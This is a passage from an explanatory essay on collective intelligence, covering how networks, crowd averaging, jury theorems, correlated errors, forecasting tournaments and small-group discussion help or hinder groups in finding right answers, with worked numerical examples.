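Losing access to a small number of excellent papers mattered most. Output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Scientists who had published more than the median before the war also saw their output fall far more than the rest. This fits the moderate version of the collective brain thesis, since even talented people needed other people's ideas.

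Some of this loss was only delay, since a biochemist who read a German paper 500 days late could still use it, though a rival might already have published the next step. The decline in work of Nobel quality suggests that individual scientists also became less able to make major discoveries. Somebody with better access may have made those discoveries instead, so the decline doesn't show that the world lost them.

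### What a wire can carry

A telegraph operator sends symbols, and the recipient has to turn them back into something useful. A merchant can send a price this way, but an expert can't send a skill that they can't put into words.

In the nineteenth century, a buyer could specify cotton yarn in a telegram because British spinners graded it by the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound. An order for "40s" meant yarn that ran to 40 × 840 = 33,600 yards a pound. But a buyer of patterned cloth had to see and feel a sample. *Spinning the Web* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2018) gives this difference as the reason the telegraph increased trade in intermediate goods, such as yarn, more than trade in finished cloth.

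The telegraph also helped new techniques spread, but mostly indirectly. Manufacturers used it to order machines, yarn and cloth. The machines contained knowledge that their makers didn't need to put into words, and manufacturers learned about production from the yarn and cloth. Juhász and Steinwender treat the telegraph and the ship as complements because much of the knowledge arrived in the shipped goods.

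Letters can also carry drawings and small specimens, and a computer network can carry data and programs. But BITNET's extra patents came from fields where knowledge is easy to write down, according to *ICT, Collaboration, and Science-Based Innovation* (2020), an earlier version of Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger's patent study.

Even physicists depend on knowledge that they don't write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using only published articles. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one.

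This may be why remote teams seem to make fewer breakthroughs. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread over several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work, which later researchers cite without also citing what came before it. The gap appeared in every field and period and at every team size. Remote colleagues were also less likely to conceive ideas and design research together when the knowledge was tacit, or hard to put into words.

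This study was observational, and researchers don't choose their partners at random. Teams may work remotely on well-defined projects that are easy to divide up, and such projects may be less likely to overturn existing ideas. Lin and colleagues give good reason to expect fewer breakthroughs from an average remote project, but a scientist with no suitable partner nearby could still gain from working with someone far away, since the alternative may be no team at all.

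### When more connection hurts

If everyone can see the best answer so far, they may all copy it and stop looking for a better one. David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied this danger in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) by simulating 100 problem-solvers. Each had a solution made of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there were 2²⁰, or about a million, possible solutions. The value of each choice depended on five others, so many solutions were local peaks, where changing any one choice made the solution worse even though a much better one existed elsewhere.

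In each round, each simulated solver copied the best solution among its contacts if that solution was better than its own. Otherwise it changed one of its own choices at random and kept the change if it helped. When all the solvers could see each other, the average score rose quickly and then stopped at a mediocre level. When they were arranged in a line and could see only their immediate neighbours, scores rose more slowly but ended higher.

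To see why, suppose six people stand in a line. The person at the left end has a solution worth 60 that no small change can improve. The person at the right end has one worth 50 that will improve by 10 points a round until it reaches 100. The other four have solutions worth 40 and no ideas of their own.

If all six can see one another, everyone copies the solution worth 60 in the first round, including the person who was on the way to 100. The group averages 60 and stays there. If they see only their neighbours, the average after one round is about 52. But the solution worth 60 would need five rounds to reach the person at the right end, who by then has found the solution worth 100. That solution then spreads to everyone.

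Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people and got the opposite result. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), groups of 16 searched a hidden map for oil in an online game lasting 15 rounds. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. Mason and Watts arranged these links in eight different ways, so that news of a good site spread quickly through some networks and slowly through others. The groups with fast networks did better, even though the researchers had designed the map to favour slow ones.

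People don't copy as mechanically as Lazer and Friedman's simulated solvers. Some of Mason and Watts's players kept exploring after a neighbour had found a good site, and how much they explored depended partly on the network. The experiment's networks also differed less from one another than the simulation's did. Every player had three contacts, whereas Lazer and Friedman compared solvers with at most two contacts to solvers with 99. The experiment lasted only 15 rounds, so a slow network may not have had time to catch up.

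In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found that partly connected groups had a clear advantage over fully connected ones. Groups of six combined ingredients to try to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. The best remedies required combining results from two promising lines of development. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead and soon abandoned one line. Partly connected groups, whose members worked in smaller subgroups with occasional exchanges, kept more variety, and some made complex remedies that no fully connected group made.

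That is a difference in reach, and it shows how full connection can reduce the variation that Henrich's formula depends on. But Derex and Boyd designed their task to require two separate lines of work, so their experiment shows that full connection can prevent a discovery, without measuring how often this happens.

Whether a group should share everything at once depends mainly on the task:

- **How many local peaks it has.** If every small improvement leads towards the same best answer, nobody loses by copying the leader. If there are many dead ends, the group needs some people to keep trying something else.
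- **Whether good answers combine.** A group that may later need to join two approaches has to keep both alive, even while one looks worse.
- **How much time there is.** A connected group is usually ahead at first, so it is the better choice when the deadline is close.

Whether a fast network helps a group also depends on how its members copy one another. In simulations published in 2016, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic found that slow networks did better than fast ones when people copied their most successful contact, but the result reversed when people copied whatever most of their contacts were doing.

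Quick communication carried little risk in the fish markets of Kerala, where deadlines were short and the best answer changed every morning. Basic science has many dead ends and long deadlines, so it should benefit more from separation. But the wartime evidence suggests that too much separation can do harm. Iaria and colleagues found that paper titles from the two sides became less alike after 1914, so the split probably did increase variety. The scientists who had relied most on research from the other side still did worse, at least up to 1930.

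A group may get most of the benefits of both working alone and constant contact by alternating between the two. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw their partners' routes all the time, some never did, and some saw them now and then. Those with occasional contact found the best routes about as often as people working alone, and their average routes were about as good as those of people in constant contact.

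## Pooling many judgements: when a crowd is more accurate than a person

People can also combine their answers without any contact. At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the dressed ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.8%.

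Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found some errors. The corrected figures are 1,208 pounds for the middle guess and 1,197 for the ox. The mean guess was exactly right, but one competitor had also guessed 1,197, so the crowd only tied with its best member.

Many of the competitors were butchers and farmers, and the contest is famous partly because the crowd's estimate was so accurate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) cites three similar tests in which the crowd was less accurate. Its mean was off by 1.8% for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% for the number of sweets in a jar and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. The best individual estimate in each test was within 2%.

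### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows (with an odd number of voters to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

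Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. Three voters are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. For n voters, the chance is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The table gives the majority's chance of being right in three cases.

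| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

If p is below one half, a larger crowd is more reliably wrong. This can happen with trick questions, or when the obvious answer is false.

The last column drops the assumption of independence. People who never meet may still have heard the same witness or read the same newspaper. In this example, the evidence is sound in three-quarters of trials, and each juror is right 70% of the time. In the other quarter the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 30% of the time. A single juror is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority verdict of even a million jurors would be right only 75% of the time, because misleading evidence would fool most of them. The Stanford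 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) therefore rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

Even that claim can fail if some voters are much better than others. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two people who are each right 60% of the time. If all three vote independently, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. If the group knew who the expert was, it would do better to let the expert decide.

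### Why the average guess beats the average guesser

For numerical estimates, a simple identity connects the crowd's error with its members' errors. Let T be the true value, xᵢ the estimate of person i, and m the mean of all the estimates. Each person's error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over everyone. The middle term disappears, because the differences from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

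(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

or, in words,

crowd error = average individual error − diversity of the estimates

with all three quantities squared. In Galton's contest, the guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, so diversity was 61.9², or about 3,830. The crowd's error was zero, so the average squared error of the individuals was also about 3,830. A typical competitor was off by some 60 pounds, and the errors cancelled out.

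Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's. This holds for any set of numbers, including random ones, but it doesn't mean that the crowd is more accurate than its best member. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 120 and 140. The first person is exactly right, while the crowd's guess is 120, with a squared error of 400. The average individual squared error is about 667, and the diversity is about 267.

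Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out that a change in diversity also changes the individual errors, so people are mistaken when they take the identity to mean, as they sometimes do, that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate. If the third person in the example guesses 160 instead of 140, diversity rises from 267 to 622, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 400 to 711. A different guess helps only if it is wrong in the opposite direction from the others, or not very wrong.

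Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also compared crowds with individuals over many contests, using 15,455 sets of professional economists' forecasts of American economic indicators. An average of 35 economists took part in each contest. The mean forecast beat every participant in only 1.5% of contests, and the median did so in 2.6%. The crowd's average error was about 20%, compared with 22% for a randomly chosen economist and 15% for the winner of each contest. A standard statistical method for extending past trends had an average error of 31%.

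Nobody could have picked the winners in advance, as with any comparison against a group's best member. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) concludes that relying on a single judge is better than averaging only if one can pick a highly skilled judge almost every time. But the crowd of economists was barely more accurate than a random economist, which suggests that the economists mostly made the same mistakes.

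### Errors that people share

Suppose the errors of n people each have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not. With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n, so a crowd of n people with correlated errors is worth only

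n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, ten people are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and an unlimited crowd is worth five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *LIMITS FOR THE PRECISION AND VALUE OF INFORMATION FROM DEPENDENT SOURCES*, who analysed this problem, call such upper limits "remarkably low".

Experts often agree far more than that. Broomell and Budescu, in *WHY ARE EXPERTS CORRELATED?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. They attribute such agreement largely to experts working from the same information. These figures shouldn't be put straight into the formula, though, because it uses only the correlation between errors, and good forecasters also agree because their forecasts are close to the truth. If errors did have a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited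 crowd would be worth only 1.25 independent people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem in a panel of nine AI models, which gave only about two independent votes' worth of information.

A fixed ceiling exists only if everyone shares errors with everyone else. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a large crowd can still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the crowd grows. Suppose 10,000 people each have errors correlated at 0.2 with ten friends and with nobody else. They are worth 10,000 / (1 + 10 × 0.2), or about 3,300, independent people. A national newspaper that misleads all 10,000 does far more damage than a thousand separate local rumours, because it gives everyone the same error.

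### Seeing other people's guesses

If shared errors are harmful, letting people see one another's guesses might make a crowd less accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006, and earned money for coming close. They answered each question five times, and between attempts they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

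When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, and the students became more confident. Someone consulting such a group might mistake its close agreement for accuracy.

In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) points out a consequence of the diversity identity that Lorenz and colleagues had missed. If diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. A later reanalysis of the data confirmed that it had. The students were therefore right to be somewhat more confident in their own answers, even though the crowd's answer was no more accurate.

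Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then ran a larger experiment, published in 2017, with 1,360 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, and revised their estimates twice. Some were in networks of 40, where everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' estimates. In these networks, the diversity of estimates, measured as the standard deviation, fell by 43%, individual errors fell by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. Control groups, who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, showed no significant change in the accuracy of the mean.

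The crowd improved because people with better first guesses changed them less. Suppose the truth is 100, Ann guesses 105 and Bob guesses 160, for a mean of 132.5. Ann moves a tenth of the way towards Bob, to 110.5, while Bob moves halfway towards Ann, to 132.5. The mean is now 121.5, which is closer to the truth. If both had moved the same distance towards each other, their guesses would have become more alike but the mean would have stayed at 132.5.

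In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else, and the result depended on that person's first guess. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that guess pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

But equal influence isn't always best. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total, including those by Lorenz and Becker. When the first guesses included a few extremely high ones, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. This is because such guesses can badly distort a simple mean, and the most influential person probably didn't make one of them.

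The problem was severe among the students in Zurich. Their mean guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Their median guess was much closer, at 130. Whoever collects the guesses can therefore often solve the problem by taking the median, without giving anyone extra influence.

### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament to find better ways of predicting world events. *Wanted*, a blog post from the tournament's second year, describes four competing teams, each with several hundred participants and about a hundred questions open at a time. The Good Judgment Project won the tournament. It was led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, and recruited thousands of volunteers.

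The tournament scored forecasters' probabilities with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Because the score is a squared error, the diversity identity applies, and the average of people's probabilities always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average.

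The project tried to improve on a plain average in several ways:

- **Training.** Randomly chosen volunteers took a course of less than an hour on reasoning about probability, for example by starting from how often similar events had happened before. Over four years, they were 6 to 11% more accurate than those without training.
- **Teams.** Other volunteers were randomly assigned to discuss the questions online in small teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone in the first year.
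- **Selection.** After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, about 60 people, into elite teams. If their success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average, but they increased their lead.

The evidence for training and teams is strong because forecasters were randomly assigned to them. The reason the elite teams did so well is less clear. Their members were talented, but they also had better colleagues and a title to live up to. About 30% of these "superforecasters" dropped out of the top 2% each year, so luck mattered too.

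The project also gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. To see why, suppose ten people each say 70%, but for ten different reasons. Anyone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than that. One formula for this adjustment turns a probability p into

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

With a = 2, 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The adjustment helped less with the elite teams, whose members had already shared their reasons with one another. It would also be a mistake to apply it to the judgements of ten people who had all read the same article.

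These results show that a group can gain more from talking than it loses by giving up some independence. Talking probably made teammates' errors more alike, but it also gave them better information and a chance to correct one another's mistakes.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. Their claim is about searching for solutions, not averaging estimates.

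They first showed this in a simulation with 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 kinds of solver. A solver looked ahead by each of its step lengths in turn, moved whenever it found a better solution, and stopped when none of the three helped. In a group, the next solver started where the previous one stopped. Groups of ten random solvers reached an average value of about 94.5, while groups of the ten best reached 92.6. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

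Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which depends on these premises:

- Solvers never move to a worse solution, and each one stops when it can't do better.
- The problem is hard enough that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one kind of solver will move on to another.
- One kind of solver is better on average than any other.
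- The groups are large, and their members come from a much larger pool that contains many copies of each kind.

If the pool is large enough, its top performers are all copies of the best solver, so a group of them gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random group almost certainly contains every kind of solver, so someone can always improve on the current solution until the group reaches the best one.

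For example, suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100. Solver P can go from 40 or 60 to 100, but gets stuck at 80. Solver Q gets stuck at 40 and 60, but can go from 80 to 100. Averaged over the four starting points, P scores 95 and Q scores 75. Two copies of P still score 95, while P and Q together score 100.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated, because solvers could move the group back and forth between two equally good solutions without making progress. It needs an extra assumption, for instance that no two solutions have the same value. Her more serious objection was that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it compares many copies of one solver, who sometimes fails, with a group that by assumption always has someone who can get past an obstacle. She also argued that the random groups in the simulation succeeded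 because of their randomness, not their diversity.

Defenders reply that the gap is easy to repair and that a simple proof can still make a useful point. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that Thompson was wrong about the simulation, and that diversity does explain the random groups' success.

But in another 2019 paper, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the kind of problem. When the values around the ring are completely random, a solver that does well on one ring has no particular advantage on the next. They made the rings smoother, so that nearby solutions had similar values. Skill then carried over from one problem to another, and groups of the best solvers could beat random groups.

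Thompson is right that the theorem tells us little about whom to hire. Its conclusion depends mostly on its third premise, and in real life there may be obstacles that nobody in the pool can get past. The theorem is useful for explaining why a group of top performers can disappoint. As with correlated errors, a tenth person who thinks like the other nine adds very little. Hong and Page also assume that solvers always agree about which of two solutions is better, but real teams often disagree unless the right answer is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it.

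## Solving a problem in a small group: when the team beats its best member

A group can fail at a problem that one of its members has already solved. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Torrance gave a problem to US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. About one crew in ten chose a wrong answer when the pilot had found the right one before the discussion, compared with a third of crews when the gunner had found it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, attribute the difference to status, since pilots rank highest in a crew and gunners lowest.

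### What a group could achieve

Ivan Steiner, another psychologist, described such failures with an equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what a group would achieve if its members combined their abilities perfectly. In Steiner's 1972 classification, it depends on the type of task.

| Type of task | Example | The group's potential | Effect of adding members |
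|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Pulling a rope, listing ideas | Sum of what the members can do | Rises steadily |
| Disjunctive | Solving a puzzle with one right answer | Best member's performance | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain roped together | Weakest member's performance | Falls |
| Discretionary | Estimating a weight | Depends on how the group combines its members' answers | Varies |

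By dividing up a conjunctive task, a group can sometimes do better than its weakest member could alone. In a climbing party, for example, the best climbers can go first over a difficult overhang and fix ropes for the others.

Under Steiner's equation, a group cannot exceed its potential, so Richard Hackman and Charles Morris added a term for process gains in 1975. On a disjunctive task, a process gain means the group has beaten its best member.

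### The chance that somebody knows

In the early 1930s Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups solved far more of them, and Shaw thought the members' interaction explained this. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955), Lorge and Solomon tested a simpler explanation, that a group of four is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the puzzle.

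If each of n people succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five people working separately each have a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A group of five would have to succeed more often than that to show that working together had helped.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Formula's prediction for groups |
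|---|---|---|---|
| Three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Move three discs without putting a larger one on a smaller one | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The formula accounts for most of the groups' advantage on the first and third puzzles, and chance could easily explain the rest. The formula fails on the second puzzle, which no individual solved, though 21 people are too few to show that the true individual success rate was zero.

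Lorge and Solomon also noticed that 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, while none of the groups did. They suggested that such puzzles have stages, and that different people may be able to do different stages. If there are s independent stages and each person has the same chance q of managing any one of them, the group's chance of success is

P = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]ˢ

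Suppose a puzzle has two stages and each person has a 45% chance at each. One person solves the whole puzzle about 20% of the time, as before. But a group of five that accepts each correct step as soon as someone finds it would succeed (1 − 0.55⁵)² of the time, or about 90%. Some of these groups solve the puzzle even though no member could have solved it alone.

Lorge and Solomon matched Shaw's results closely with a two-stage model, but they chose some of its numbers to get that match. The model shows how a group could beat its best member without any deep interaction, but it doesn't show that Shaw's students worked that way.

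### Groups that pass the test

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues used a code-breaking problem in which ten letters, A to J, stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the solver proposes an equation such as A + D, receives the answer in letters, makes a guess about the code and learns whether the guess is right. Some equations reveal much more than others. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters learns which letters stand for 4 and 5.

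*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports that groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials and proposed more complex equations than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of five did no better than groups of three, and pairs only matched two people working separately, according to Scientific American. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also reports that groups of three beat the best individuals on similar problems.

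The groups reasoned better, since they got more out of each trial. But someone who needs more trials may still break the code, so these results don't show that the groups could solve problems their members couldn't solve alone.

The Wason selection task is better evidence of that, because most people who try it alone get it wrong. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

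About 10% of people find the answer alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*, by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. They found that 9% of the individuals and 75% of the groups were right. With p = 0.09, Lorge and Solomon's formula predicts only 38% for a group of five and 43% for a group of six. Twenty groups is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and many other experiments have found similarly low scores for individuals. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had built better arguments together, not merely followed their strongest member.

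### Why argument helps

Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On their account, people use it to find reasons that will persuade others, and to decide whether others' reasons are worth accepting. This would explain why people who reason alone tend to look for support for what they already believe, and settle for weak arguments when nobody objects.

The same habits can be useful in a group. A student who has picked E and 4 has little reason to look for a mistake until someone else picks the 7. Each then looks for reasons to support their own answer, which divides the work between them, and checks the other's reasons more strictly than their own. The argument for turning over the 7 passes this check because anyone can follow it.

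In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the claim about strictness. People solved logic problems and explained their answers. A few minutes later, they saw one of their own explanations presented as somebody else's. About half didn't notice, and more than half of those rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

This experiment supports Mercier and Sperber's description of how people argue. For judging groups, that description matters more than whether reasoning evolved for arguing. Their account also predicts that discussion will fail when everyone starts with the same wrong answer, because nobody has a reason to attack it. A Times Higher Education review of their later book notes that group deliberation doesn't always succeed.

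Discussion also helps less when nobody can prove the right answer. Groups did much worse than their best members in Meslec and colleagues' survival exercise, where someone who knew the experts' ranking would have had trouble showing it was correct.

### Taking turns to speak

Diehl and Stroebe tested several explanations for why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. They concluded that the main cause was production blocking, which happens because only one person can speak at a time. While the others wait, they may forget their ideas, decide they aren't worth mentioning, or be too busy listening to think of new ones.

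To isolate this effect, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was talking. Those who had to wait for the light before speaking produced only about half as many ideas as those who could ignore it, even when they couldn't hear the others. Telling people that the experimenters would assess them individually, which should have discouraged laziness, made much less difference.

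If waiting to speak is the problem, letting everyone contribute at once should solve it. Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich had groups type their ideas into networked computers, where members could read one another's ideas whenever they liked. In their 1993 study, typing removed the process loss that speech had caused. Groups of 12 produced more ideas than 12 people typing alone, and groups of six produced about as many as six people alone.

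### Facts that only one person knows

Groups should have an advantage when each member knows something different, but they often waste it. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good points. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only a few of the good ones. The members of each group still had all the information between them, yet fewer than a quarter of the groups chose A.

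Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Groups miss it partly because a fact everybody knows has more chances to come up. If each of five people has a 20% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all five know comes up with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, while a fact that only one of them knows comes up 20% of the time. This is the same calculation as Lorge and Solomon's, but here it puts the group at a disadvantage because it favors facts everyone already knows.

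People also arrive with a preference based on the facts they have, and they easily discount new facts that contradict it. Often they all prefer the same wrong candidate, so they have no disagreement to make them look further. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the information was split among the members than when everyone had all of it.

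The experimenters distributed the facts so that the early favourite would be wrong. In ordinary meetings, the facts that everyone knows may point to the right answer. But a group has most to offer when its members know different things, which is also when the weakness appears.

### Making less effort

Around 1900 the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that the more people pulled on a rope, the less each of them pulled. Either they were pulling at different moments or they were trying less hard. Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated these two explanations in 1979 by asking students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Sometimes a student shouted alone while believing that five others were shouting too.

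In real groups of six, students produced 36% as much sound per person as they did alone. Those who only believed they were in a group of six produced 74%. Reduced effort therefore accounted for 26 percentage points of the loss. The other 38 points came from poor coordination, for example when people shouted at slightly different times.

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck distinguish three reasons why people try less hard in groups. In social loafing, people relax because nobody can tell what each of them contributed. In free-riding, they make less effort because they think their contribution will hardly affect the result. In the sucker effect, they hold back because they suspect others are doing so. All three tend to get worse as groups grow. Lumen Learning reports that people loaf less when the group has a strong identity and its members care about doing well.

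Problem-solving groups may suffer less from social loafing than rope-pullers do, because members can usually tell who suggested an answer. Free-riding is a greater risk, because a weak member who expects someone else to solve the puzzle may stop trying. This does the group little harm unless that member could have supplied a stage of the solution that the others missed.

### When the second person makes things worse

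Bahador Bahrami and colleagues (2010) studied pairs who had to decide which of two brief displays contained a slightly brighter patch. Each person first decided alone. If they disagreed, they discussed it and made a joint choice. The displays had already gone, so neither could prove their answer to the other, but they could say how sure they were.

Let s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to the difference between the displays. In Bahrami and colleagues' model, each person reports how strong the signal seemed relative to the noise in their own perception. Adding the two reports adds the signals, while the combined noise grows only by a factor of √2. The result is

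pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

If both people have a sensitivity of 1, the pair's is 1.41, so it does better than either alone. If the second person's sensitivity is only 0.5, the pair's is 1.06, which is only slightly better than the first person alone. At 0.3, the pair's falls to 0.92, and the first person would do better alone. The second person's sensitivity has to be above √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for the pair to do better than the first person.

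The experiments fitted this prediction. Pairs with similar sensitivity beat their better member, and pairs with very different sensitivity did worse, including when the experimenters had secretly made one person's display harder to see. The less reliable observers judged their confidence by their own standards, so they were too confident and made the pair's decisions worse.

A pair who knew exactly how reliable each person was could weight their opinions accordingly and reach a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is always at least slightly higher than the better member's. The loss therefore comes from not knowing whom to trust, much as it did in Torrance's aircrews. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also cites a later study in which working together increased errors most among overconfident pairs.

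### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. Such a factor would show that some groups are consistently better than others, but not that those groups beat their best members. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats the two questions as separate lines of research.

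In the first study, 40 groups of three brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between task scores was 0.28, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation. A group's score on that factor predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. A second study, with 152 groups, had similar results.

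The figure of 43% is less impressive than it sounds. With five completely unrelated tasks, the largest factor would still account for at least 20%. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, its share is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With k = 5 and r = 0.28, that gives 42%. The factor therefore adds little to the finding that the tasks were weakly correlated, although tests of individual intelligence also typically give shares of 30 to 50%.

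The result that attracted the most attention was how little the members' own intelligence seemed to matter. Across both studies, the group factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and when members shared the conversation more evenly. Groups with more women also did better, mostly because women scored higher on the test of reading emotions.

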